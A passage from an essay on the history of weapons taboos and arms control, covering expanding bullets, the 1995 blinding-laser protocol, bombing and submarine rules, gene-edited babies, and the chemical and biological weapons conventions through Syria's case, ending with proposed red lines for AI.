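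The 1868 declaration became more important in the 1890s, when a British factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making a bullet that expanded inside the body. The government argued that this "dum-dum" bullet was lawful because it did not explode. It had more trouble answering critics who said the bullet violated the spirit of the declaration. At The Hague in 1899, the British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, argued that the bullet was unnecessary in "civilized" wars but essential against "a savage" who kept charging after several wounds. The other powers banned it anyway, some of them mainly because the ban would hurt Britain. Britain accepted the ban by 1907 because it was worried about its reputation, although some of its officers still wanted the bullet.

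When campaigners attach a new rule to one that people already accept, political scientists call the tactic grafting. Lamberth and Scharre see a similar connection between ancient prohibitions on poison and the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons. The dum-dum affair also shows that governments can help build a norm for selfish reasons. The rule against expanding bullets has lasted, although the bullets have gained defenders. Police forces now use them widely because they are less likely to pass through one person and hit another.

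### The campaign against blinding lasers

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is the best modern example of a rule made before a weapon was widely used. By then armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and several countries were developing lasers to damage an enemy's sights or eyes. Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*.

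*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) is an account by an ICRC lawyer who took part in the negotiations. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. A few states that were interested in the weapons objected. Most of the others had never heard of them and thought they were science fiction.

The ICRC then spent several years collecting evidence. Between 1989 and 1991 it held four meetings of experts, including laser specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers. They had to answer governments that said it was better to be blind than dead, and that blindness was no worse than other battlefield injuries. Many officials accepted limits that protected civilians but could not see why there should be a limit on the harm done to enemy soldiers. The experts disagreed about whether existing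 law prohibited blinding, but most favoured a specific rule.

Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) perhaps best answers the claim that blinding is kinder than killing. A soldier just blinded on a battlefield is easier to shoot, so the laser would often be a first step towards killing him. The report adds that about half of the wounded in modern wars return to duty within fifty days, whereas a blinded soldier never recovers his sight.

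Public anger over landmines created the opportunity for a treaty on blinding lasers. In 1993 it prompted France to request a review of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to which states can add protocols about particular weapons. Most governments did not want to be distracted from mines, and only persistent Swedish pressure left room on the agenda for a laser protocol. In 1994 the ICRC published a brochure entitled *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918 … Lasers 1990s?* with a picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War on its cover. The ICRC had almost no laser victims to show, so it used victims of an older weapon that people already abhorred.

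Medical associations, organisations for blind people and groups of war veterans joined the campaign for a laser ban. The European Parliament and the Organization of African Unity added support for the ban to their resolutions on landmines. By January 1995 twenty-five countries had spoken in favour, and only the United States opposed a new protocol outright. But the review conference was likely to work by consensus, which would let a single government block the protocol.

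Two weapons then made the danger look real. In the spring of 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser at an arms fair, and its leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers as a major application. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which mounted on an M-16 rifle and, according to the army, could burn a human retina from 3,000 feet away. Both products helped the campaign, because governments could no longer dismiss blinding lasers as a fantasy or expect only a few rich armies to have them.

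### Why the Pentagon gave way, and what it kept

In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes. Senator Patrick Leahy and two congressmen had already urged the administration to support a ban, and in July 51 members of Congress signed a letter to Defense Secretary William Perry. On 31 August the army awarded a contract for fifty of its rifle-mounted lasers. The next day Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations on a ban.

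The Pentagon was giving up very little. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on these laser weapons without fully fielding one. After interviewing people who worked on the programmes, Human Rights Watch concluded that the lasers would add little in a major battle, where other weapons could do the job better. Their supporters had turned to arguing for uses such as counterinsurgency and peacekeeping. Human Rights Watch wanted the lasers banned, so it is not a neutral judge, but the army's failure to fully field them fits its conclusion.

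Some officials had their own doubts. An earlier Human Rights Watch report (1995) described how the Marines took a secret laser to Somalia, where senior defence officials reportedly stopped its experimental use at the last moment for "humane reasons". The United States also had its own soldiers to protect. In the 1980s, when American officials suspected the Soviet Union of developing similar weapons, they complained about the effect on morale. In October 1995 the Pentagon said that one reason for cancelling the rifle-mounted laser was to stop a dangerous weapon from proliferating.

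The negotiators met in Vienna that autumn and settled the protocol in about four half-day sessions. The British and American delegations feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges. Germany replied that the conference should worry about the victims of blinding instead. In the end the delegates put the duty on states, which must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid causing permanent blindness.

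The protocol forbids states to use or transfer a laser designed to blind permanently, even if blinding is only one of its combat functions. Militaries kept a good deal:

- They can still use lasers for targeting, measuring distances and attacking optical equipment, and the protocol does not cover incidental blinding from such uses.
- The ban applies only to weapons designed to damage the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses.
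- States may develop, produce and stockpile the prohibited weapons. Ten countries wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it.

The exception for incidental blinding by lasers used against optical equipment is a serious loophole, because a laser aimed at binoculars leaves them intact and blinds the person looking through them. Doswald-Beck argues that such blinding is deliberate, so the exception doesn't cover it. That interpretation is sensible, but a government that wanted the weapon could dispute it.

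So far governments have not tried very hard to exploit the gaps. The Chinese laser appears to have gone off the market, and Lamberth and Scharre count the ban as a success. Just before the protocol took effect, Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) had warned that new "dazzling" lasers, supposedly meant to have only temporary effects, could be blinding weapons in disguise.

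States banned blinding lasers before armies had come to rely on them. The ICRC welcomed the protocol as the first ban on a weapon before its deployment since 1868, in a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), but this is only roughly true. British warships carried a dazzling laser in the early 1980s. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) also reports the ICRC's account of an American soldier blinded by a flash from an Iraqi bunker while looking through a rangefinder in the 1991 Gulf War.

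Landmines had maimed large numbers of civilians and were the main reason for holding the conference. Yet the delegates in Vienna completed only the laser protocol, as the Stockholm research institute SIPRI records. Visible suffering had led governments to negotiate, but armies already used mines and were slower to give them up. The wider ban on mines came two years later through a separate treaty, which the United States did not join.

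### Bombing from the air

Governments tried to restrict bombing before there were any bombers. In 1899 delegates at The Hague agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons for five years. The delegates gave up little, because balloons were so inaccurate, and they set a time limit because they expected steerable balloons to be more accurate. Britain refused to ratify the agreement.

By the second Hague conference in 1907, the aeroplane had been invented. France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed renewing the ban. Britain now supported it because aircraft threatened its naval advantage. Governments had switched sides as their expectations about the weapon changed, and the renewed declaration never received general ratification. The conference also prohibited attacks "by whatever means" on undefended towns.

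That rule depended on a distinction between defended and undefended towns, which soon broke down. A town with soldiers and guns was arguably defended, even if it had no effective protection against bombers. In 1911, during a war with the Ottoman Empire, an Italian pilot became the first to drop bombs from an aeroplane, and by 1918 all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

Between the wars, governments tried again to restrict bombing. A commission of jurists drafted rules in 1923 that would have banned bombing meant to terrorise civilians, but the states concerned never adopted them. In 1932 the United States proposed abolishing all bombers. Some governments objected that the ban would not remove the threat, because a country could convert its airliners into bombers.

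Germany and Britain nevertheless began the Second World War by avoiding deliberate attacks on each other's cities. Lamberth and Scharre attribute Hitler's initial restraint to fear of retaliation. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then launched the Blitz. The restraint had little chance of lasting once both sides were ready to retaliate, because a navigation error was enough to break it.

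Even without the accidental bombing of London, something else might well have ended the restraint, because both governments believed that bombing might help win the war and both had the aircraft to do it.

Some scholars argue that even failed rules are useful because later campaigners can build on them. In 1915 France felt it had to justify bombing German factories by saying the factories made poison gas. The League of Nations cited the unadopted rules of 1923 when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China. In 1977 states finally agreed on detailed treaty rules about air attacks. The argument has some force, but given enough time almost any failure can be called a partial success, and the early rules did very little for people living in cities during the Second World War.

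### Submarines and merchant ships

The submarine rules were clear, but submarine crews could not follow them safely. Under the old law of the sea, a warship had to warn a merchant ship and see to the safety of its crew before sinking it. For a submarine, this meant surfacing and giving up its main protection. As Lamberth and Scharre recount, Germany initially tried to comply in the First World War, but found that even a lightly armed merchant ship could endanger a surfaced submarine. Germany later stopped trying to comply.

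In the London agreements of 1930 and 1936, governments applied the old rule to submarines again. Germany accepted it in 1936. On the first day of Britain's war with Germany in September 1939, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning. The submarine's captain apparently mistook the liner for an armed ship, and Berlin had not yet authorised such attacks. But restrictions soon lapsed. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which made surfacing to give warning even more dangerous for a submarine. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

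After the war the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the submarine rules, but it cited British and American practice as a reason not to base his sentence on those violations. By then breaking the rules no longer brought much shame, because all the main users of submarines had done it.

Governments had known since 1917 what was wrong with the rule, but in the 1930s they restated it without fixing it. They could have banned submarines altogether, as Britain had proposed in the 1920s, but states with weaker navies wanted to keep them because they were one of the few ways to threaten a great naval power.

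### Gene-edited babies

Human gene editing is a civilian case in which someone openly broke a new norm. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. The girls could pass these changes on to their own children.

Some countries already prohibited heritable gene editing. In 2015 the organisers of an international scientific summit had also called it irresponsible to go ahead without solving the safety problems and reaching broad social agreement. They set conditions rather than an absolute ban, so scientists could disagree about when a particular experiment would be acceptable.

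Soon after He's announcement, more than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the work, and his university dismissed him. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. Scientists elsewhere disagreed about whether to call for a formal moratorium, but very few defended what He had done.

He's experiment clearly violated the norm but seems to have strengthened it, at least for a while. Other scientists did not treat it as permission to do the same, and the shock led to stricter laws in China.

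Restraint was much easier with embryo editing than between armed rivals, though. Parents who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can usually screen embryos instead, and no government feared defeat if another country's scientists edited embryos first. The violator was also an individual whom his own government could imprison, which nobody can do to a great power.

### What makes success more likely

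Lamberth and Scharre identify factors that help explain these outcomes. They first ask whether states want a restriction, which depends on how horrible a weapon seems and how useful it is. "Horrible" covers weapons that upset the political or military balance as well as those that cause cruel injuries. They then ask whether restraint is practical. Restraint is easier when the rule is clear, armed forces can reliably obey it, few states need to agree, and each can check on the others.

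Blinding lasers and the bombing of cities make a useful comparison:

| Factor | Blinding lasers | Bombing of cities |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived horror | High, once campaigners had linked lasers to gas | High, especially after the attack on Guernica in 1937 |
| Military value | Low or doubtful | Potentially decisive, in the view of many governments |
| Clarity | Moderate: the ban depends on what the designer intended | Poor: "undefended" and "military target" were open to dispute |
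| States needed | Many, because the weapon was small and could spread | Few at first, mainly the leading air powers |
| Ability to verify | Poor: the protocol has no inspections | Good for attacks, poor for intentions |

Military value separates the two cases most clearly. Lamberth and Scharre similarly conclude, from a wider set of examples, that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Lasers do not have many more favourable entries than the other case, because the ban has loopholes and no inspectors, and it needed support from many countries.

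This creates a selection problem in learning from past taboos. If states mostly ban weapons that few of them want, the many successful bans are little help in judging whether states could give up something important. Lamberth and Scharre mention successful early restrictions on placing nuclear weapons on the seabed and building military bases on the moon, but governments had other places to put their weapons and no urgent need for a moon base.

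Some successes are still meaningful despite the selection problem. Stigma can stop a military from improving a weapon's usefulness, as with small nuclear weapons. Britain gave up the dum-dum bullet while some of its officers still valued it. Military value is also hard to measure independently of the outcome, because after a ban succeeds, people may remember the weapon as less promising than it seemed at the time.

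A weapon's high expected value can even create support for banning it. Britain wanted to restrict bombing because it expected aircraft to weaken its navy, and Britain's rivals wanted to ban a bullet that mainly benefited the British army. Governments tend to favour limiting weapons that would help other countries. In a race, the country that is behind therefore has more reason to propose a ban than the country that is ahead. The leading country will probably suspect, perhaps correctly, that the proposal is a trick.

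States usually need to see each other complying to stay in an agreement, whatever their reasons for joining it. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation by one side nearly always led to violations by the other. Democracies were somewhat more likely to keep to a treaty after an opponent broke it, but Morrow judged that "Unilateral restraint is rare." Lamberth and Scharre also find that a rule's legal status makes little difference to its success, since states have broken binding treaties and respected informal understandings. A treaty is more useful for setting out exactly what each side expects of the other.

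### Whether a norm needs a catastrophe

Governments can act before a disaster, though advocates of AI safeguards sometimes say they won't. Campaigners won the laser protocol with very few victims to point to. They still needed a substitute for a disaster, and used the memory of gas warfare and an arms manufacturer's advertisement.

Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, argue that fear can help build a taboo. They draw on the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote in 1979 that modern technology threatened the continuation of human life. Jonas thought that people agree more easily on the evils they must avoid than on the good they hope to achieve, and that imagining a technology's worst consequences lets them see what they need to protect before they lose it. Kritski and Almeida apply this to autonomous systems that might select targets, speed up wars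 and escape effective human oversight. They argue that a shared understanding of such dangers could give governments the urgency to set limits, as they say fear of nuclear catastrophe once helped build support for arms control.

The history of bombing does not fit this argument well. Europeans in the 1930s were terrified of air raids, and many expected a future war to begin with the destruction of their cities. German and Italian aircraft confirmed the fear in 1937, when they bombed Guernica and killed civilians. Governments still failed to agree on a ban, and Britain and Germany built more bombers, because each government also feared being the only one without them.

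Kritski and Almeida observe that Washington and Beijing both see risks in advanced AI, but each worries that restraint would give the other an advantage. Fear is therefore more likely to produce a norm when both sides fear the same event and neither can protect itself by getting ahead. A cheap laser could still blind an American soldier who had a better one, so superiority offered the Pentagon little protection. If a government believes that a lead in AI will keep it safe, frightening it about what AI can do may convince it to go faster.

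## Chemical and biological weapons: from a ban on use to a ban on possession

The nuclear taboo has not led governments to give up nuclear weapons, but governments eventually agreed to ban the possession of chemical weapons. They first banned the use of poison gas in war in 1925. Over the following decades, the leading military powers still stockpiled tens of thousands of tonnes of it, and several governments used it. A treaty banning possession opened for signature in 1993, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared.

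### The rule of 1899 and the gas war

At The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The promise applied only in wars between countries that had made it, and it lapsed if any other country joined the fighting. Price and Tannenwald think the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter.

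On 22 April 1915 German troops released about 160 tonnes of chlorine near the Belgian town of Ypres. They got around the declaration by releasing the gas from cylinders in their trenches instead of firing it in shells, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons* explains. This legal argument was weak, because the same conference had also banned poison and poisoned weapons. Germany also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces with artillery. The other major armies soon adopted it.

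By the end of the war, armies had released about 124,200 tonnes of chemical agents, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2020), which now oversees the ban. *One hundred years of chemical weapons*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, puts the casualties at 1.3 million, including more than 90,000 deaths. Gas caused only about one in a hundred of the war's military deaths.

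### The Geneva Protocol and the right to retaliate

Gas might well have become an ordinary weapon after 1918. Price and Tannenwald trace its special reputation partly to a lobbying campaign that backfired. Chemical companies in the United States and Britain wanted protective tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to avoid being closed in peacetime. Both exaggerated the horrors of future gas attacks to show why their countries needed to prepare. Opponents of gas described the same horrors, so hardly anyone disputed them, and the alarm led to new efforts to ban the weapon.

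At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised governments to treat gas like high explosives, which armies could use against each other but not against cities. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, proposed an absolute ban on first use instead. The delegates agreed, partly because they thought they were only repeating earlier bans and partly because the ban would not stop anyone from preparing for chemical war. The Washington treaty never came into effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol three years later.

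The Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their manufacture or storage. Many governments, including those of Britain, France and the Soviet Union, also reserved the right to retaliate with gas if an enemy used it against them, so for them the Protocol was in effect a promise not to use gas first. This left each of them with a reason to keep a stockpile, which gave its neighbours reason to worry.

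The United States signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1975. During the Senate's hearings, Senator David Reed complained that a ban would force Americans to blow up or bayonet "the next savage race" they fought, when they could instead use gas to blind the enemy for an hour and disarm him. A League of Nations disarmament conference might have extended the ban to possession, but it collapsed in 1934 while Japan expanded into China and Europe rearmed.

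### Why armies held back in the Second World War

Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan used it in China. Japan has still not finished destroying the chemical weapons its army left there. Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026) reports a Chinese complaint that Japan has missed four deadlines and may miss the next one, in 2027.

The major powers did not use gas against one another, although they had prepared to. Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent unknown to the Allies. After the war, the victors dumped much of Germany's stock and their own into the sea. *The legacy of chemical weapons, a century on from the ban*, from Scientists for Global Responsibility, gives the total dumped as hundreds of thousands of tonnes and perhaps as much as a million.

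Mutual deterrence explains much of this restraint. Germany and Britain could each have gassed the other's cities but did not, while Italy and Japan used gas on enemies who could not retaliate in kind. By most accounts, a chemical industry executive told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too. They could not, but the error gave Germany another reason not to use gas first.

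A second explanation is that gas was not worth using. Price and Tannenwald concede that soldiers could protect themselves better against gas than against any other new offensive weapon of the period. They take this as a sign that its fearsome image did not come from its physical properties. A sceptic could use the same fact to argue that generals gave up gas easily because masks protected soldiers from it. Both could be right, since the public may dread a weapon that generals find disappointing.

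Richard Price, a political scientist who wrote a book on the chemical weapons taboo, attributes the taboo more to politics and luck than to the nature of gas. He argues that later diplomats based each new ban on a promise that nobody had taken seriously in 1899. Governments also came to treat abstaining from gas as a mark of a civilised nation, which made gas harder to use against countries they regarded as equals and easier to use against people they looked down on. Italy, for example, claimed that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of "the rank of a civilized nation".

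Ethiopia and China are consistent with both deterrence and Price's account, so they are little help in choosing between the two. Better evidence comes from wars in which armies did not use gas although they faced no threat of retaliation in kind. Price and Tannenwald list several, including the Korean War and the French wars in Indochina and Algeria. The American decision not to gas Japanese troops on the Pacific islands is a similar case. It also suggests that by 1945 the norm protected more enemies than Price's distinction between civilised and uncivilised ones implies, because wartime Americans commonly described the Japanese as savages. Fear of retaliation probably mattered most between Germany and the Allies, and the norm where there was little threat of retaliation.

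### Iraq breaks the rule

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents during its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988. By common estimates, these weapons caused tens of thousands of Iranian casualties. In 1988 Iraq also used them against Kurdish civilians in northern Iraq, killing more than 5,000, according to Paul Walker's *Three Decades of Chemical Weapons Elimination* (2019).

UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran. The Security Council condemned their use but imposed no sanctions on Iraq for it, and several powerful governments preferred an Iraqi victory to an Iranian one. When nobody punishes a breach, the victim has a strong reason to acquire the weapon, and Iran responded this way. It announced in 1998 that it had begun developing a chemical weapons capability late in the war as a deterrent, and had ended the effort after the ceasefire.

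Price and Tannenwald nevertheless see signs that the norm had grown stronger since the First World War. Germany in 1915 and Senator Reed in the 1920s had openly argued that gas was humane. Iraq did not admit to using it until the last year of its war with Iran, and then claimed to support the general ban while pleading self-defence. The Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told a European audience that they saw the matter differently because they lived "on a civilized continent". These statements are fair evidence of what governments felt able to say in public, but the norm did not protect the Iranians and Kurds whom Iraq gassed.

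In response to the attacks, a group of countries began coordinating export controls in 1985 on the chemicals and equipment needed to make chemical weapons. Negotiations on a treaty against possession had moved slowly for years, but the attacks helped speed them up towards the end of the decade.

### How the superpowers gave up their stocks

In the late Cold War, the Soviet Union had about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States had 28,600, together roughly 94% of all the stocks that governments later declared. Paul Walker writes that both came to see these weapons as militarily irrelevant. Many of the bombs and shells were corroding and leaking, endangering the troops who handled them, and most of their launch systems were no longer available. Each superpower could also threaten the other with nuclear weapons to deter a gas attack.

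Obsolescence alone did not produce a treaty, because neither side would give up its gas on the other's word. John Walker, who worked on arms control at the British Foreign Office from 1985, writes in *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making* (2022) that it took some twenty years of talks after 1972 to agree on a text. He thinks the end of the Cold War helped make agreement possible. Moscow resisted intrusive inspection for most of the talks, but in 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted that inspectors could go to suspect sites at short notice and that the host would have no right to refuse.

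The United States had wanted to keep a small reserve of gas until other countries had disarmed, and to preserve its right to retaliate with it. President George H. W. Bush dropped both demands in May 1991. Giving up the right to retaliate was important because that right had justified stockpiles since 1925.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. It forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons under any circumstances, and requires them to destroy the ones they have. Its main parts work as follows:

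- The Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including chemicals that nobody had discovered in 1993. Lists of particular substances determine what inspectors check, but do not limit the ban.
- Each member declares its weapons and its relevant factories. OPCW inspectors then watch the destruction and make regular visits to the civilian chemical industry.
- A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for a challenge inspection at short notice. In the treaty's first quarter-century no member made such a request.

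The United Nations (2022) counts industry among the groups that worked for the Convention over many years, even though chemical companies had a lot to lose from inspectors in their plants. Their cooperation made it practical to monitor a huge civilian industry that uses many of the same ingredients as weapons makers.

Destroying the stocks took much longer than the negotiators had expected. The Convention gave members ten years, with a possible extension to 2012, and both Russia and the United States missed the final deadline. Other members let them continue because they could see the work was under way. Russia finished in 2017 with $2–3 billion in foreign help, much of it from the United States. American inspectors who visited one large Russian depot in 1994 had found poor security and no accurate inventory, so Washington had its own reasons to pay for its former rival's disarmament. The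 United States destroyed its last declared weapons in July 2023. Eight countries had declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents.

Inspection worked well for declared weapons but less well for hidden ones. After Muammar Gaddafi's fall in 2011, Libya's new authorities revealed about 500 chemical artillery shells that his government had concealed. The British government says Russian operatives used the nerve agent novichok in England in 2018, the year after Russia announced that it had finished destroying its chemical weapons. Russia denies responsibility.

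### Biological weapons: a ban on possession without inspectors

Governments banned the possession of biological weapons twenty years before that of chemical weapons, partly because the biological ban required much less of them. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would unilaterally give up its biological weapons. Many officers regarded germs as slow and unpredictable on the battlefield, and the country still had nuclear weapons. Britain had proposed dealing with biological weapons separately because the chemical talks were stuck.

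The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto any investigation. An earlier British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but negotiators dropped that provision. The treaty also permits work on dangerous germs for protective and peaceful purposes. A laboratory that studies anthrax to make a vaccine needs many of the same skills and machines as one that makes a weapon.

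The Soviet Union signed the Convention, became one of the states that kept its official text, and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. In the early 1970s its leaders created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy director, later estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. Its work covered diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Alibek said that one plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year if war had broken out.

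In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons plant, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and outsiders could not investigate on site until the Soviet Union collapsed. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then showed that the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

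Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and told British intelligence about the larger programme. The American and British governments then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private and won visits to some of the sites. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop. Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors, so other governments could not confirm that the programme had ended.

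Alibek said that he and his colleagues had justified their work by assuming that the Americans were cheating too and that Nixon's renunciation was a trick. In December 1991 he joined a Soviet delegation that inspected four American sites, and he concluded that the United States had no biological weapons programme. By his account, the military still wanted a report saying that it had one. He defected the following year.

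The Soviet belief that the United States was cheating was probably part motive and part excuse. Soviet generals also wanted the weapons for their own sake, and Biopreparat's managers had budgets to defend. People who are breaking a rule may find it especially easy to believe that others are breaking it too. The United States had disarmed, but the Soviet Union gave it almost no credit, and without inspectors an honest official in Moscow had no good way to show that the suspicion was false.

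Members tried during the 1990s to add inspections to the Convention. The talks failed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets. The Convention now has 189 members but still has no inspectors.

### Syria after 2013

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed more than 1,000 people in Eastern Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus. The United States and its allies threatened air strikes. Under American and Russian pressure, President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September and declared 1,308 tonnes of chemicals, most of which were shipped abroad to be destroyed.

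That October, Price (2013) argued that the attack was "actually reinforcing" the taboo. Both sides in the civil war denied having used gas, many governments condemned it, and Syria had agreed to disarm. His judgement was reasonable at the time, but the attacks continued for years. Paul Walker mentions a study that counted 336 attacks since 2012, although he does not vouch for the figure.

In 2014 the OPCW created a fact-finding mission in Syria, but it could report only whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them. A joint investigation with the United Nations began naming those responsible in 2015. It blamed the Syrian military for sarin and chlorine attacks and Islamic State for attacks with mustard gas. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the extension of the joint investigation's mandate in 2017. The following year the OPCW's members gave the organisation its own team to identify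 those responsible, which did not depend on the Security Council.

The team's fifth report, published by the OPCW (2026) in January, covers a single incident at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, in which a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine and injured 35 people whom the team could name. For this one incident, the investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and had samples and munition remnants examined. They apply a standard of "reasonable grounds" to believe, which is lower than a criminal court would require, and they cannot convict anyone. One of their earlier reports covers the Douma attack of April 2018, in which chlorine killed 43 people, according to Arab News' *Watchdog blames Syria’s air force for deadly chlorine attack* (2023).

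Assad's government faced only limited penalties for using chemical weapons. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017 after a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, and struck again with Britain and France after the Douma attack. The strikes did little lasting damage to Assad's position in the war. In April 2021 the OPCW's members voted to suspend some of Syria's rights, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Russia, China and Iran voted against. Syria, the first country to receive this penalty, lost its vote and its right to stand for the executive council or hold office, according to the human rights group SNHR, but it remained a member. A government that had gassed its own citizens was unlikely to change course to regain these rights.

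Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in and gave the attribution team full access to the country for the first time. The United Nations reported in January 2026, in *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, besides the 26 Assad's government had declared. In May inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The 2013 agreement had therefore removed a great deal of gas without ending Assad's programme.

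The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). Its members had originally required Syria to complete a list of measures first. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* notes that 19 of the 26 known problems with Syria's declaration were still unresolved, so Syria regained its rights more for cooperating than for completing disarmament. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs. Soon afterwards, Syria's UN envoy said the country was preparing its first court hearing over the use of chemical weapons, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). Russia continued to question the findings against Assad's government.

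The norm against chemical weapons has largely recovered in Syria, but mainly because the government that broke it lost a civil war. The new leaders also see giving up these weapons as one way to get sanctions lifted and establish normal relations with the West. This is some evidence for Price's argument that governments treat rejecting chemical weapons as a condition of respectability.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could not agree on a final document at its 2018 review conference because they were so divided over allegations of use, according to EUISS's *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*. In November 2026 Britain told the other members that the norm was under greater pressure than at any time since they signed the treaty. Its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, published by the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, accuses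 Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. The Convention allows police to use these chemicals but forbids them as a method of warfare. Britain was also concerned about reports of chemical attacks in Sudan. It is not a neutral witness, because it supports Ukraine against Russia, but it was asking the OPCW to establish independently who was responsible in Ukraine.

The inspectors are also short of money. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports that members had not paid about a quarter of the year's budget and that the organisation's head had asked all divisions to pause operational work.

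### What had to change before states disarmed

The treaty against possessing poison gas came sixty-eight years after the ban on using it, and destroying the declared stocks took another thirty. Drafting accounts for little of the delay, since negotiators finished within about five years of the Soviet Union's decision to accept intrusive inspections, after fifteen years of slow talks. By then, relations between the superpowers had improved, and both had a lot of ageing gas that they no longer much wanted.

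The older norm made their decision easier. It had discouraged armies from relying on gas, so fewer officers had a reason to defend keeping it, and it gave campaigners a rule that nearly every government already claimed to accept. But for most of the Cold War, the superpowers had kept tens of thousands of tonnes of nerve agent and mustard gas despite this norm. Each saw its own stockpile as a precaution as long as it thought the other might use gas.

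The superpowers also had substitutes for gas in nuclear weapons and powerful conventional forces, and Nixon could abandon biological weapons for the same reason. A government that expects AI to decide wars would have no such substitute if it gave up its most capable systems.

States without substitutes for chemical weapons have been slower to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Price and Tannenwald describe how Arab governments resisted it, arguing that it would take away their chemical weapons while Israel and the Western powers kept nuclear ones. These governments objected to this inequality and mostly did not defend the use of gas. Egypt has still not joined.

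## Which uses of AI could carry a taboo

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows chlorine for treating water but bans it as a weapon. A taboo on the misuse of AI would likewise have to target specific acts that people find repugnant and can recognise when they happen.

Campaigners and scientists mostly propose taboos on the same few uses of AI: deciding to launch nuclear weapons, making biological or chemical weapons, killing people with autonomous weapons, running mass surveillance and propaganda, and attacking civilian infrastructure.

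### The lists of red lines

Campaigners call such prohibitions red lines. In September 2025 two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including former national presidents and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They ask governments to agree on red lines, and on ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026.

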